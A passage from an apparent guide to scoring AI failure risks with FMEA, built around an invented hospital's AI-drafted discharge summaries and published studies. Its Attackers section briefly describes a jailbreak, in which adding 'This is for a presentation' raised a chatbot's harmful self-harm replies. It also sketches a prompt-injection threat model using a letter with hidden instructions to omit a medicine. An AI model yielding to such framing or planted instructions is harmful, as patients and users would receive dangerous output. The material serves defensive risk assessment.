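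Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, compared test sets with real use for Ash, a mental-health chatbot. On two published test sets, Ash responded appropriately almost every time. On a third, it gave harmful responses to 0.4% of prompts about self-harm and 9.9% of prompts about substance abuse. They also audited 20,000 real conversations and found three in which a user mentioned self-harm and received no crisis resources. The test and audit results are hard to compare because the tests covered only the conversational model, while in real use a separate safety classifier also checked users' messages. But a team choosing an O score from the test sets alone could have justified almost any band.

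The best basis for the occurrence score is a random sample of real cases from the site where people use the system, as in the discharge audit. Staff can collect such a sample before full deployment by checking every output during a trial period.

### Counting exposure

Exposure is the amount of use over which someone counts failures, measured in drafts, miles, task-hours or tool calls. The choice of unit can change the score. Stamatis and colleagues report their three misses as 0.015% of all 20,000 conversations and 0.38% of the 800 that a language model had flagged as possibly involving self-harm or suicide. These figures score 2 and 3 on the hospital's scale. Clinicians confirmed a risk in 80 conversations that the safety classifier had missed. Three out of 80 is 3.75%, which scores 4.

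The first figure helps estimate how many misses to expect in a month of use. The last is the rate at which the conversational model failed when the classifier had already failed. Stamatis and colleagues, most of whom work for Ash's developer, call their rate a lower bound because clinicians read only the conversations that the language model had flagged.

The same question applies to the discharge summaries. If the average draft lists eight medicines and each affected draft omits one, 30 omissions affect 3% of drafts but less than 0.4% of medicines. Counting medicines would lower A's score from 4 to 3 without any improvement in the model. The hospital counts drafts because each patient receives one summary.

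Incident reports usually contain no exposure data. Pan and colleagues show how much this matters, using reports of disengagements from self-driving car tests on Californian roads between December 2017 and November 2019. A disengagement is a moment when the car leaves autonomous mode.

| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 |
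| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 |

Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate, because its cars drove much further. A ranking by counts alone would have made it the worst of the four. Pan and colleagues therefore use written accounts of AI incidents to classify causes, not to calculate rates.

Incident counts are often unreliable too, because many failures go unreported. In *Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot for Parkinson's disease*, researchers searched for failures instead of waiting for complaints. Automatic screening reduced 2,035 conversations to 212 that needed closer attention, and experts confirmed five critical failures. Four of the five were in the group the automatic measures rated good. Five in 2,035 is about 0.25%, but there may have been more among the conversations nobody examined closely.

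A hospital that has only incident reports can use them to add rows to the worksheet, but it should mark O as unknown. To score O, it needs a log that counts every draft and an audit of a random sample.

### Drift and new versions

An occurrence score also gets out of date. Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs, or in what the right answer is, that makes earlier test results less valid. The hospital might start treating sicker patients, or a new guideline might change the usual dose of a common medicine. Ranjith describes a model whose accuracy falls from 94% to 87% in six months without setting off an alert. He gives no source for the figures, but they show how a modest-sounding drop in accuracy can more than double the error rate.

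Rates can also improve. Cruise's disengagements per mile fell by about 7% a month in the Californian data, so after a year the rate was around 42% of its earlier level. The two-year average of 0.120 was too low for the start of the period and too high for the end.

Pan and colleagues could not distinguish an apparent decline of about 2% a month in Waymo's rate from no change after they allowed for the variation in its monthly counts. The counts varied around the trend about twice as much as independent events would. The researchers advise continued monitoring in such cases.

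New versions cause more abrupt changes. Pan and colleagues regard test evidence as valid only for the exact configuration tested, so a new prompt, tool or document collection can invalidate it even if the model is the same. The team should therefore write the version and date beside each O score.

The hospital can keep auditing a random sample of drafts to detect drift between updates, but a small sample can easily miss it. Suppose auditors check 100 drafts a month and investigate if they find seven or more omitted medicines. If the true rate stays at 3%, they will investigate needlessly in about 3% of months. If it doubles to 6%, they will have only about a 39% chance of noticing in any given month. Checking three months together, and investigating if there are 15 or more omissions in 300 drafts, raises that chance to about 80% but delays the warning.

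Rerunning the system on a fixed set of old records after every change is a check that takes less work. It can show that a new version handles those records worse, but not that the patients have changed.

### Repeated runs of one prompt

A language model may produce a correct draft from a patient's record on one run and omit a medicine on the next. An audit of one draft per patient gives a fair estimate of the average error rate, but it can't show whether 3% of records contain something that always leads to an omission, such as an unreadable scan, or every record has a 3% chance of an omission on each run.

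Running each record ten times would distinguish the two situations. In the first, 97% of records would have no omission in any of the ten runs, compared with about 74% (0.97¹⁰) in the second. Pan and colleagues recommend reporting how often all of a set number of repeated runs succeed, along with the usual average.

The figure that should determine O depends on how people use the system. If the hospital generates one draft per patient, the team should use the average. If an agent performs the same task ten times a day and a single error is enough to cause the harm, the team should count any day with an error as a failure. The auditors must not treat the repeated runs as new cases, because ten drafts from each of 100 records are still evidence about only 100 patients.

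Repeated runs also matter when a model does the checking. Stamatis and colleagues had their language model examine every conversation four times. They flagged a conversation in the September 2025 batch if one of the four results was positive, but required three positives for December. All three misses came from September. Since the stricter rule sent fewer December conversations to the clinicians, the absence of misses that month is not good evidence that the chatbot had improved.

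### Attackers

Everything so far assumes that cases arrive more or less by chance, but an attacker chooses which inputs to give the model. Mercolli and colleagues discuss adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that a person can hardly see but that cause a model to make a wrong prediction. A random sample of scans will almost never contain one, so 30,000 scans without a failure are no evidence that the model would withstand an attack. The rate of these failures may be zero for years, and then it will depend on how often an attacker chooses to attack.

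In their FMEA, Mercolli and colleagues give lack of model robustness an occurrence score of 3 out of 10, assuming no malicious attacks and only expected inputs. To address attacks, they ask for a threat model that describes the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and for tests of the worst case within those limits. They want vendors to share both with users. A hospital without this information has to assume the worst possible risk.

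Worst-case tests measure how often a system fails only once someone attacks it. When Stamatis and colleagues added the sentence "This is for a presentation" to the self-harm prompts, Ash's harmful responses rose from 0.4% to 10%, or from 3 to 5 on the hospital's scale. The test can't show how many users will try such a sentence, and that number may jump when somebody posts the trick online.

For the discharge summaries, a threat model might describe someone who can send the hospital a letter containing hidden instructions, can't see the AI model, and wants one medicine left out. The attack then gets its own row, where the analysts can replace O with the access the attacker would need and how often the attack succeeded in tests.

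Regulators are considering approaches that do not use frequency. On 18 August 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) released a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). The discussion paper proposes grading each function by how independently it acts and by the consequences of relying on a wrong output. It requests comments and changes no policy. This grading does not require an estimate of how often attackers will strike. But it would be little help in deciding whether the hospital should deal first with omitted medicines or wrong doses, because both come from the same function and so involve the same level of independence.

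### From error rates to the probability of harm

Medical-device makers have to estimate how often patients come to harm, which is a further step from how often a model errs. ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, describes a chain in which a hazard leads to a hazardous situation and then to harm. As *Supporting Risk Management for Medical Devices via the Riskman Ontology and Shapes* (2024) explains, analysts often split the probability in two:

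P = P₁ × P₂

P₁ is the probability that the hazard leads to a hazardous situation, and P₂ is the probability that the situation results in harm. P₂ is similar to β in the military criticality formula, where β is the probability that an effect follows once a failure mode has occurred.

The preprint *Leveraging simulation to provide a practical framework for assessing the novel scope* uses measured error rates to estimate P₁ and P₂ for a chatbot talking to a user who might be suicidal. The researchers tested 14 open-source language models, with between 270 million and 70 billion parameters, on detecting suicidal thoughts, requests for therapy and conversations that resembled therapy. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote the test conversations, and psychiatrists checked them. The researchers then used each model's false-negative rate, the share of real positives it missed, in their estimates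 of both probabilities.

P₁ ranged from 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ to 2.6 × 10⁻⁴, and P₂ from 7.1 × 10⁻⁵ to 9.6 × 10⁻³. Multiplying the two highest values gives about one case of harm in 400,000, and multiplying the two lowest gives about one in 700 billion. Larger models generally performed better, with notable exceptions.

The range is wide enough that the choice of model and assumptions matters more than any single figure. Nobody could check the lowest P₁ directly, because the formula for failure-free cases requires about 150 million of them. The test data are also weakest for the most important cases, the suicidal and therapy-like conversations, because Gemini made frequent errors when writing them. The researchers present the method as a way to make assumptions explicit and identify where real-world evidence is needed. That use is more defensible than taking the method's output as the probability of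 harm.

An analyst should check what such an estimate includes before entering it in the O column. The 0.2% for wrong doses is the share of drafts that contain a wrong dose before the physician reads them. A probability of harm would already allow for the physician catching some of the errors, so entering it in the O column would count that check twice, once there and again in the detectability score.

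## Scoring severity

The severity score (S) rates what a failure does to a person, or to the whole system, if nothing stops it. This can differ greatly from the size of the model's error. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025), doctors looked for errors in 100 summaries written by GPT-4, and a senior physician rated the potential harm of each error. The highest-rated error was a single phrase that attributed a patient's vertigo to a likely stroke when the diagnosis was migraine. Another summary left out every radiology result, which was a much larger error but scored lower.

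Automatic comparison of texts doesn't help much either. *Adapted Large Language Models Can Outperform Medical Experts in Clinical Text Summarization* (Van Veen, Van Uden and colleagues, 2023) found correlations of only about 0.2 between four common similarity measures and physicians' preferences between summaries.

The score also depends on how far the analyst traces the effect. In the medical-imaging FMEA by Mercolli and colleagues, a wrong prediction from a model that lacks robustness has the effect "faulty AI output" and a severity of 8 out of 10. In a later row, a doctor misinterprets the data because of faulty AI output, the effect is "patient damage", and the severity is 10. Both rows can describe the same event. Ranking them by severity would make the doctor's mistake look worse than the model's, when the only difference is where the analyst stopped tracing the effect. Analysts can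 avoid this by tracing every row through to the patient before scoring it.

### Choosing the levels

The military safety standard MIL-STD-882E has four severity categories. "Catastrophic" covers death, permanent total disability or a loss of at least $10 million. "Critical" includes permanent partial disability and injuries that put three or more people in hospital. "Marginal" includes an injury that makes someone miss at least a day of work, and "negligible" is anything less. The standard numbers them from 1 for catastrophic to 4 for negligible, so an analyst who copied the numbers into an FMEA, where higher scores mean greater severity, would reverse the ranking.

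Radiotherapy departments use a finer scale from the task group of American medical physicists mentioned in the last section. *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (Emert, Vallhagen Dahlgren et al., 2026) applies it to proton therapy. A score of 1 means no effects, 2 and 3 mean inconvenience, and 4 means a minor error in the radiation dose. Scores of 5 and 6 mean limited toxicity or an underdosed tumour, 7 and 8 mean potentially serious toxicity or underdosing, 9 means possibly very serious toxicity or underdosing, and 10 means catastrophe. The ten scores share seven descriptions, so two analysts who agree that the toxicity would be limited can still differ by a point.

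Williams and colleagues adapted a scale from a US government health agency to rate potential rather than actual harm. The scale runs from 0 to 7. Each level has its own description, but levels 4 and 5 both include lifelong bodily or psychological injury. Level 4 adds greater susceptibility to disease and level 5 adds disfigurement, a small difference for a busy reviewer to judge.

The hospital in the invented example uses five levels. The table matches them roughly to the other scales.

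| Hospital's level | Military category | Radiotherapy scale | Williams and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: no effect | Negligible | 1 | 0 |
| 2: inconvenience or extra monitoring | Negligible | 2–3 | 1–2 |
| 3: temporary harm | Marginal or critical | 4–6 | 3 |
| 4: lasting harm | Critical, or catastrophic if disability is total | 7–9 | 4–6 |
| 5: death | Catastrophic | 10 | 7 |

A five-level scale loses some detail. A lost fingertip and permanent paralysis both score 4, whereas the military standard would put total disability in the same category as death. But staff can usually tell whether a patient would recover, so the boundary between 3 and 4 is easier to apply than the one between 5 and 6 on the radiotherapy scale.

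### Scoring the discharge summaries

The hospital's analysts score A (a current medicine is omitted) at 4, B (a dose is wrong) at 5 and C (the follow-up date is wrong) at 2. They assume that the physician has signed the draft without noticing the error, because they count her review under detectability. Mercolli and colleagues likewise ignore existing quality checks in their first round of scoring. The analysts score the worst credible outcome, meaning one that the clinicians among them could imagine seeing in practice.

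B scores 5 because ten times the intended dose of insulin can kill a patient within hours. The two wrong doses in the audit may both have been harmless. They help estimate how often doses are wrong, but two cases are far too few to show how bad the next one could be.

A scores 4 because a patient who stops taking an anticoagulant, a medicine that prevents blood clots, may have a stroke and be left disabled. This is the most debatable of the three scores. The analysts chose 4 because more people survive a stroke than die of one, but 5 would also be reasonable, and A would then tie with B.

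C scores 2 because the clinic has its own list of appointments. A patient who comes on the wrong day gets a new date, and the clinic telephones anyone who doesn't come. This control belongs in the severity score because it limits the harm after the error has reached the patient. At a hospital where nobody followed up missed appointments, a wrong date could delay a cancer diagnosis by months, and C would score 4. The analysts should note beside the score that it assumes the clinic follows up missed appointments.

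A's severity score should reflect how bad a stroke would be, even though most patients who miss an anticoagulant for a few weeks will not have one. The likelihood of harm belongs in the factor β of the military criticality formula. Van Veen and colleagues also separated the two, asking physicians to rate, for the worse of two summaries, first the extent of possible harm (none, mild or moderate, severe or death) and then its likelihood (low, medium or high).

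Clinicians should have the final word on these scores, since language models and experts can disagree over severity, as the section on repeatability discusses.

### One failure mode, many harms

Severity is hard to score mainly because a failure mode rarely has just one effect. Mode A covers an omitted vitamin as well as an omitted anticoagulant. Suppose 27 of the 30 omissions in the audit were of vitamins, laxatives and other medicines the patients could safely miss, and three were of anticoagulants. The analysts could score the worst credible case, score the typical case, or split the mode in two.

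| Row | Drafts affected, out of 1,000 | O | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, worst credible case | 30 | 4 | 4 |
| A, typical case | 30 | 4 | 1 |
| A1: an anticoagulant is omitted | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| A2: a low-risk medicine is omitted | 27 | 4 | 1 |
| B: a dose is wrong | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| C: the follow-up date is wrong | 80 | 5 | 2 |

Scoring the worst credible case ensures that the severity score accounts for anticoagulants, and it requires no data on the mix of medicines. However, it combines the severity of the rare omissions with the frequency of all omissions. An O of 4 and an S of 4 would fit a hospital where about 3% of drafts omit an anticoagulant, but the audit found 0.3%, so A ranks too high. The rule also stops being useful if the analysts can imagine a route to death for every row, because every row then scores 5.

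Scoring severity by the typical case makes the occurrence and severity scores describe the same events. But A's score drops to 1, below C's, and the hospital might spend its money on correcting appointment dates while anticoagulants go missing. The rule also needs enough failures to show what is typical, and B has only two.

Splitting gives each harm its own frequency and can determine the order of some rows. This comparison ignores detectability for now. As a single row scored at its worst, A is more frequent than B but less severe, so their order depends on how the team combines the scores. After the split, A1 has the same occurrence score as B and a lower severity score, so B comes first under any sensible rule. By the same reasoning, C comes before A2.

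Splitting a failure mode into separate rows leaves fewer cases for estimating each row's occurrence. Three cases in 1,000 give a 95% interval of about 0.06% to 0.87%, which spans two of the hospital's occurrence bands. Splitting further can also hide a problem. If ten kinds of dangerous omission each affected 0.03% of drafts, each row would score 2 for occurrence, although together they would affect 0.3% and score 3.

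Splitting the row is the best of the three methods if there are enough cases. Otherwise, scoring the worst credible case is safer. The hospital's analysts keep A as one row with a severity of 4 in their first ranking and plan to split it after a larger audit.

### Why averages mislead

A team with plenty of data might want to replace the single score with an average. Pan and colleagues give a simple measure of this kind:

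R ≈ P(violation) × E[severity | violation]

The first term is the probability that the system breaks a safety requirement. The second is the expected (average) severity of a violation. Pan and colleagues warn that severity is often heavy-tailed for AI agents, meaning that most failures are benign but a few are catastrophic.

Two agents can have the same R but need different responses. Suppose each breaks a rule in 1% of its tasks. Every violation by the first costs £100 to put right. Of every 1,000 violations by the second, 999 cost nothing and one deletes a customer database, at a cost of £100,000. Both average £100 per violation, so R is £1 per task for both. The first agent's owner can treat the cost as a running expense, but the second agent's owner needs something that blocks deletions.

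The second agent's average is also hard to measure. If reviewers examine 100 of its violations, there is about a 90% chance that none will be the expensive kind, in which case they will estimate the average cost at zero. If they find one, their estimate will be about £1,000, ten times too high. Pan and colleagues recommend concentrating tests on the conditions where severe failures are most likely, because random tests may rarely reach those conditions.

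The emergency summaries showed a similar pattern. Their errors had a mean harm score of only 0.57 out of 7, but two scored 4 and the false stroke scored 6. Ranking the types of error by mean score is also questionable, because hallucinations had the lowest mean (0.42, against 0.67 for omissions and 0.70 for inaccuracies) even though the false stroke was a hallucination. GPT-4 had filled in a passage that someone had redacted to protect the patient's identity, so this error may be rarer with complete records, but it would be no less harmful.

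The 0.57 is also an average of ordinal labels, whereas the formula needs severity in real units, such as pounds or days of illness.

Counting the failures at or above a chosen severity level is more informative. *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026) compared an AI system's errors with experts' disagreements over records of patients with myeloma, a blood cancer. The overall rates were similar, at 12.2% and 13.6% of 469 cases. But 33 of the system's 57 errors were clinically significant, compared with 12 of the 64 expert disagreements, so serious errors by the system were nearly three times as common as serious disagreements between experts.

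### The same error in different uses

The severity of a failure depends on how the model is used. A model that assigns diagnosis codes from doctors' notes might code a heart attack as indigestion. If the billing department uses that code, the hospital sends a wrong invoice and later corrects it, which scores a 2 at most. If the emergency department uses it to decide who sees a doctor first, the patient may die in the waiting room. The developer therefore can't assign a single severity score that fits both uses.

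For the same reason, a hospital has to rescore severity when it uses an existing output for a new purpose. If the discharge summaries began to feed an automatic dispensing system, a wrong dose might pass through fewer people before reaching the patient, even though the model was unchanged.

The severity of an agent's failure depends on what the agent has permission to do. Pan and colleagues judge a reasoning failure by the consequence of the action it leads to. An agent that can only search a database returns the wrong records when it misreads a request, but one that can also edit the database could overwrite those records. Removing permission to edit lowers the severity even if the agent's reasoning doesn't improve.

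### Small harms to many people

A severity score usually describes the harm to one person. If the hospital discharges 20,000 patients a year and 8% of summaries give the wrong follow-up date, 1,600 patients are affected, but C stays at 2 because each is only inconvenienced. The occurrence score doesn't reflect the scale either, because it reaches its maximum at 5% and would be the same if 80% of the dates were wrong.

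The military standard partly accounts for the number of people harmed by rating three people in hospital as worse than one. A hospital could instead add a column for the number of people a single event affects. That would distinguish one wrong date from a faulty update that moves every appointment by a month, or one misdirected letter from a leak of the whole patient database. The leak should have its own row in any case, since it has different causes and needs different controls.

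### Faults early in development

The ML FMEA takes its severity scores from an analysis of the whole system, but a team may have to score a labelling mistake before anyone has done that analysis or decided what the model is for.

In that situation, "not yet traced" would be a more honest entry than the 3 out of 5 many people would put down, because a 3 would be read as moderate harm when nobody knows the severity. If the intended use is known, the team can provisionally use the score of the worst system failure the fault could cause. For example, a labelling mistake that might cause fracture software to miss children's fractures would get the severity score of a missed fracture.

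A fault tree can help find these connections. It starts from a harm, such as a wrong treatment, and works backwards through its possible causes. Mercolli and colleagues use one alongside their FMEA. At an "or" gate, any one cause can produce the failure, while an "and" gate requires several causes to occur together. If a labelling mistake leads to the harm through "or" gates alone, the team has good reason to give the mistake the harm's full severity score.

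The drawback of borrowing is that most faults in developing a medical model could somehow contribute to a death. Nearly every row then scores 5, and the ranking depends almost entirely on occurrence and detectability.

### Harms without a common unit

The hospital's five levels describe bodily harm, so they have no obvious place for a leaked psychiatric history or a model that gives women worse summaries than men. Many teams still score every kind of effect on one scale. *Data-driven FMEA approach for hazard identification and risk evaluation in digital health* uses a single severity score from 1 to 10 for effects on patients, data integrity and system performance.

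In a worked example in *TAI-PRM*, Vyhmeister and Castane (2024) analysed software that detects human bodies in a factory to support production control. The project was at an early stage and had no failure records, so experts supplied the scores. They scored training data that represent human traits poorly at 5 for severity. They gave a 10 to the lack of protocols for explaining the system's decisions, and another 10 to the lack of a contingency plan. A gap that might leave the software unable to recognise some workers was therefore rated half as severe as a missing explanation. Vyhmeister and Castane then combined the resulting RPNs with equal weights, and the total was low enough for the project to tolerate the risk. The total does not show how the experts traded safety against transparency.

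The alternative is a separate scale for each type of harm. On a privacy scale, level 2 might be a summary sent to the wrong ward, and level 5 the publication of thousands of psychiatric records. People who understand each harm could then score it: clinicians for injury, a data protection officer for privacy, and members of the affected groups for discrimination. This would suit the fairness versions of FMEA described earlier. A failure that injures nobody but exposes everyone's records would also show up on the privacy scale.

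The main argument against separate scales is that the hospital has one budget, so someone still has to decide whether to fix the privacy problem or the dosing problem first. If the two can't be compared on the worksheet, a manager will compare them in a meeting and may leave no record of the reasons. Readers will also tend to treat a 4 for privacy as equal to a 4 for injury, although nobody intended it. In the military standard, the comparison is at least explicit. Death and a $10 million loss fall in the same category, so anyone who disagrees can see that and dispute it.

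For the discharge summaries, one scale of bodily harm is enough, because A, B and C all harm the patient through treatment. If the analysts add a row for summaries sent to the wrong person, they should score it on a separate privacy scale. They should also record which privacy level they would treat as urgently as a lasting injury, and who decided this.

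## Scoring detectability

A high detectability score (D) means that people will probably miss the failure. The score depends on who or what is checking, as well as on the failure mode. A pharmacist with the prescription open on a screen will spot a wrong dose at once, while a patient who has never taken the medicine will probably swallow it. An assessor therefore has to record who or what detects the failure, when, and what harm can still be prevented at that point.

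Faught, Klages and colleagues, in *Implementing Generative AI in Radiation Oncology*, asked six medical physicists how a language model might fail when answering questions about their department's policies. The physicists then independently scored each failure, including its "lack of detectability". The only failure that all six had identified was the model's limited ability to handle changes in policy. A physicist who helped write the new policy would notice an outdated answer immediately, but a colleague who didn't know the policy would have no reason to doubt it. Averaging the six detectability scores is therefore of little use unless all the scorers had the same kind of user in mind.

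Assessors also differ over whether to count the checks a department already has. Two radiotherapy analyses took their scales from the same task group of American medical physicists, but *A Modular System for Treating Moving Anatomical Targets With Scanned Ion Beams* scores D as if no safety check existed, while *Standardization of radiation therapy quality control system through mutual quality control* assumes the institution's existing quality controls are in place. A fault that a daily check reliably catches could score 9 under the first rule and 2 under the second.

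Mercolli and colleagues score D under both assumptions. In the first round, a medical-imaging model that lacks robustness gets a D of 10 because its wrong predictions may go unnoticed. In the second, the team can lower D if the physicians who interpret the output stop the errors. Comparing the rounds shows how much the ranking depends on those physicians, but the lower score still needs evidence that they catch the errors.

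D depends just as much on which harm is being scored. In *A method for empirically validating FMEA RPN scores*, a radiotherapy clinic calculated D from its own quality-control records. It got 10 for inaccurate contours (the outlines that staff draw around organs when planning treatment), where a published table gives 5. The clinic had recorded every inaccuracy, including ones too trivial to affect a patient, such as a missing slice outside the irradiated area. The published score was for contours bad enough to cause limited toxicity or an underdose. In the discharge example, A (a current medicine is omitted) has a severity of 4 because of anticoagulants, so its D should describe how often physicians miss an omitted anticoagulant, not an omitted vitamin.

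### Detection in testing and in use

There are at least four points at which somebody or something could catch a wrong dose in a discharge summary.

| Point | Detector | Harm still preventable |
|---|---|---|
| Before the hospital adopts the model | Testers who compare drafts with old records | All wrong doses from the faults they find and fix |
| When the model produces a draft | Software that compares the draft with the prescription system | Any effect on the patient, if the software blocks the draft |
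| At signature | The physician | Any effect on the patient |
| After discharge | A pharmacist or the family doctor | Further wrong doses, perhaps not the first |

Car makers originally used "detectability" to mean the first of these, detection before delivery. The German car industry association, VDA, now treats detection in use separately. According to its *Technical risk analysis of software-based functionalities* (2025), S, O and D in a design FMEA describe how well engineers have safeguarded a product during development. A supplementary analysis, FMEA-MSR (monitoring and system response), covers the customer's use of it. The team follows the same seven steps, from planning to documentation, but also scores how often a fault arises in use (frequency, F) and how well the system detects it and responds (monitoring, M).

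For the cooling pump in the first section, a one-hour factory test belongs under D. It would find a badly machined impeller but not a sound one that will wear out in three years. The flow meter belongs under M, along with any response to its alarm. If the controller throttles the engine back when the flow drops, the engine loses power instead of overheating. VDA notes that detection combined with a response may reduce the severity of the effect.

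The same reasoning applies to software that compares each draft with the prescription system. It should get a much better M if it blocks the draft until someone resolves a mismatch than if it writes the mismatch to a log that a manager reads on Fridays.

VDA acknowledges that FMEA-MSR covers only operating states that the team knows about and has defined. Suppose the hospital's software checks whether each dose falls within the usual range. It will block a tenfold insulin overdose but allow an outdated dose from before last month's change, because the old and new doses are both within the range.

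### Why people miss AI errors

A language model can write a wrong dose in the same confident prose as a right one, whereas failing machinery often makes a noise or runs hot. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited 565 notes from three commercial AI scribes, which draft clinical notes from consultations, and found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of them. Some notes of telephone consultations described a physical examination, which the doctor could not have carried out. The doctor who made the call would notice the error on a careful reading, but a colleague reading the note a year later would not.

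Biro and colleagues tested physician review of AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, a safeguard similar to the commonly cited one of having a clinician sign every note. They showed 20 primary care physicians 18 drafts, four of which contained errors, according to PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Physicians sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts without any edits, and 13 to 15 of the 20 failed to deal with the errors adequately, as epocrates reports. Three quarters of the physicians considered the drafts safe. The study was a simulation, so physicians may have taken less care than with their own patients, or more because researchers were watching.

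Omissions seem especially hard to catch because the reader has to recognise what is absent, as *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, points out. A physician can question a dose she sees, but to notice a missing medicine she has to remember the full list or have it on another screen. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) offers slight support. An automated checker found fewer errors in the drafts that clinicians used than in those they discarded (0.27 against 0.69 per draft). Wrong names and other patients' data were less common in the used drafts, but failures to escalate care were 1.1 percentage points more common. Clinicians used only 132 drafts, so that difference amounts to one or two messages.

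Some evidence suggests that omissions are not especially hard to catch, at least for people. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites a planted-error study by Biro's group in which physicians caught omissions at roughly the same rate as objective errors. A hospital should test whether omissions are harder to catch in its own task before assuming that they are.

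People may also check less as they come to trust a system. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites research finding that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and that training and instructions have not prevented it. The paper distinguishes a reviewer who defers to the machine from one who has lost the skill to check it. Loss of skill may explain why, after clinics introduced AI to help find polyps during colonoscopies, doctors' detection rate for adenomas (growths that can turn into cancer) fell from 28.4% to 22.4% in procedures without AI. This comes from an observational study, so changes in the patients or in the doctors' effort could also explain the fall.

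A better automatic checker can make staff lose more skill. In a numerical illustration by Gan and Gan, an organisation with the least informative checker detects 86.8% of errors while the checker works and 75.0% when it first fails. With the most informative checker, it detects 99.3% but has little incentive to keep its staff in practice, so detection drops to 21.5% when the checker fails. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, but they are a reason to ask, for any low D score that depends on software, what would happen if the software failed.

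Human review can still work well. *For the record* reports that review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Speech recognition may be a favourable case, because a misheard word often makes no sense and the clinician remembers what she dictated.

### An aid for reviewers

Software can direct a reviewer's attention to possible omissions. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents an aid that highlights sentences in the source record that look important but that the summary appears to omit. It also flags summary sentences that lack support.

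Three clinicians each reviewed 25 consultation transcripts and hospital records alongside their AI-written summaries. The researchers randomly assigned 37 of the 75 reviews to be done with the aid and 38 without it. In each review, the clinician highlighted important source sentences missing from the summary, then edited the summary. The table shows the average share of omissions that the clinicians highlighted themselves.

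| Clinician | Without the aid | With the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 71% |
| 2 | 63% | 76% |
| 3 | 20% | 33% |
| All reviews | 50.4% | 60.3% |

The improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). Differences between clinicians were much larger than the aid's average effect, so a D score from one reviewer is weak evidence about a department.

Bedi and colleagues also give a higher figure of 79.0%, which counts an omission as covered if either the clinician or the aid highlighted it. This would be the right figure for D only if clinicians dealt with everything the aid flagged, and they highlighted only about half of its omission flags themselves. In an automated comparison of the edited summaries, editing reduced the omission rate by about 12 percentage points with or without the aid. On this evidence, the aid showed clinicians more omissions without taking more of their time,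 but did not clearly lead to better summaries.

The study's design is another reason for caution. All three clinicians were co-authors, and they reviewed benchmark documents rather than their own patients' records. GPT-5 determined which missing sentences counted as omissions, and its list included only 15.2% of the sentences that clinicians highlighted without the aid. Either the clinicians highlighted a lot of unimportant text or their judgments of importance differed from GPT-5's.

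### Planting errors in the discharge summaries

The hospital in the invented example needs to know what share of errors its physicians miss. It can't learn this from their corrections alone, because a missed error leaves no correction. It could compare the audited drafts with the signed versions to see whether physicians caught the 30 omitted medicines and 80 wrong dates, but the drafts contain only two wrong doses, too few to estimate the share missed. The hospital therefore plants 50 errors of each kind.

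Staff put one error in each of 150 drafts that auditors have found correct. They mix these into about 3,000 routine drafts and spread them across all the physicians. The physicians know that the hospital runs such tests, but not when. After a physician signs a summary, a colleague removes any remaining planted error before the summary leaves the hospital. For A, staff delete only medicines whose omission could cause serious harm.

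Hospitals and other users of FMEA often define D by the percentage of failures detected. For the two Tehran intensive care units, for example, Yousefinezhadi and colleagues give a 10 if staff detect fewer than 10% of failures and a 1 if they detect more than 90%. The discharge team uses the percentage missed, which avoids some confusion because the score rises with the percentage. A failure scores 1 if physicians miss fewer than 5% of cases, 2 if they miss 5–20%, 3 if 20–50%, 4 if 50–80%, and 5 if more than 80%.

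| Failure mode | Missed, out of 50 | Share missed | 95% interval | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a current medicine is omitted | 30 | 60% | 45–74% | 4 |
| B: a dose is wrong | 5 | 10% | 3–22% | 2 |
| C: the follow-up date is wrong | 15 | 30% | 18–45% | 3 |

Physicians check most doses against the prescription chart but rarely go through the whole medicine list, so they miss far more omissions than wrong doses. The intervals for A and B don't overlap, so that difference is unlikely to be chance. The exact scores are less certain because every interval crosses a boundary between bands, and B's score could be 1, 2 or 3. If the shares stayed the same, testing with about 120 planted errors of each kind would narrow each interval enough to fit within a single band. The cautious rule for occurrence, which uses the upper end of the interval, would raise B's score to 3, but the hospital keeps it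 at 2 for its first ranking and records the interval beside it.

Fifty wrong doses in 3,000 drafts is about eight times the rate in the audit. Physicians who have found several wrong doses in a month may start looking harder for them, and the 10% miss rate would then be too low for normal conditions. Planting 50 wrong doses at the audit's rate would take 25,000 drafts.

The hospital should also count how often physicians change something that was right. A physician who queries every dose will catch all the planted errors but waste hours of a pharmacist's time. In the illustration by Gan and Gan, letting the false-alarm rate rise from 5% to 20% raises detection at the start of the checker's failure from 21.5% to 50.6%, with no change in skill. Two departments with the same D may therefore differ a good deal in how well they check.

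Five bands are too coarse to show some improvements. In the trial of the reviewing aid, clinicians missed 49.6% of omissions without the aid and 39.7% with it. If every flag counted as a catch, they would still have missed 21.0%. All three rates score 3, so a team that wants to know whether a new check works should compare the percentages.

### Checkers with the same blind spots

A second model could check every draft for much less than the cost of employing another physician. Fox and colleagues tested eight such designs on pairs of clinical notes, one correct and one with a single planted error. They measured how often the checking model scored the flawed note below the correct one, where 0.5 is chance. The designs reached 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was an added or altered statement, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission. Rewording the instructions or taking votes didn't make the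 checkers usable for omissions.

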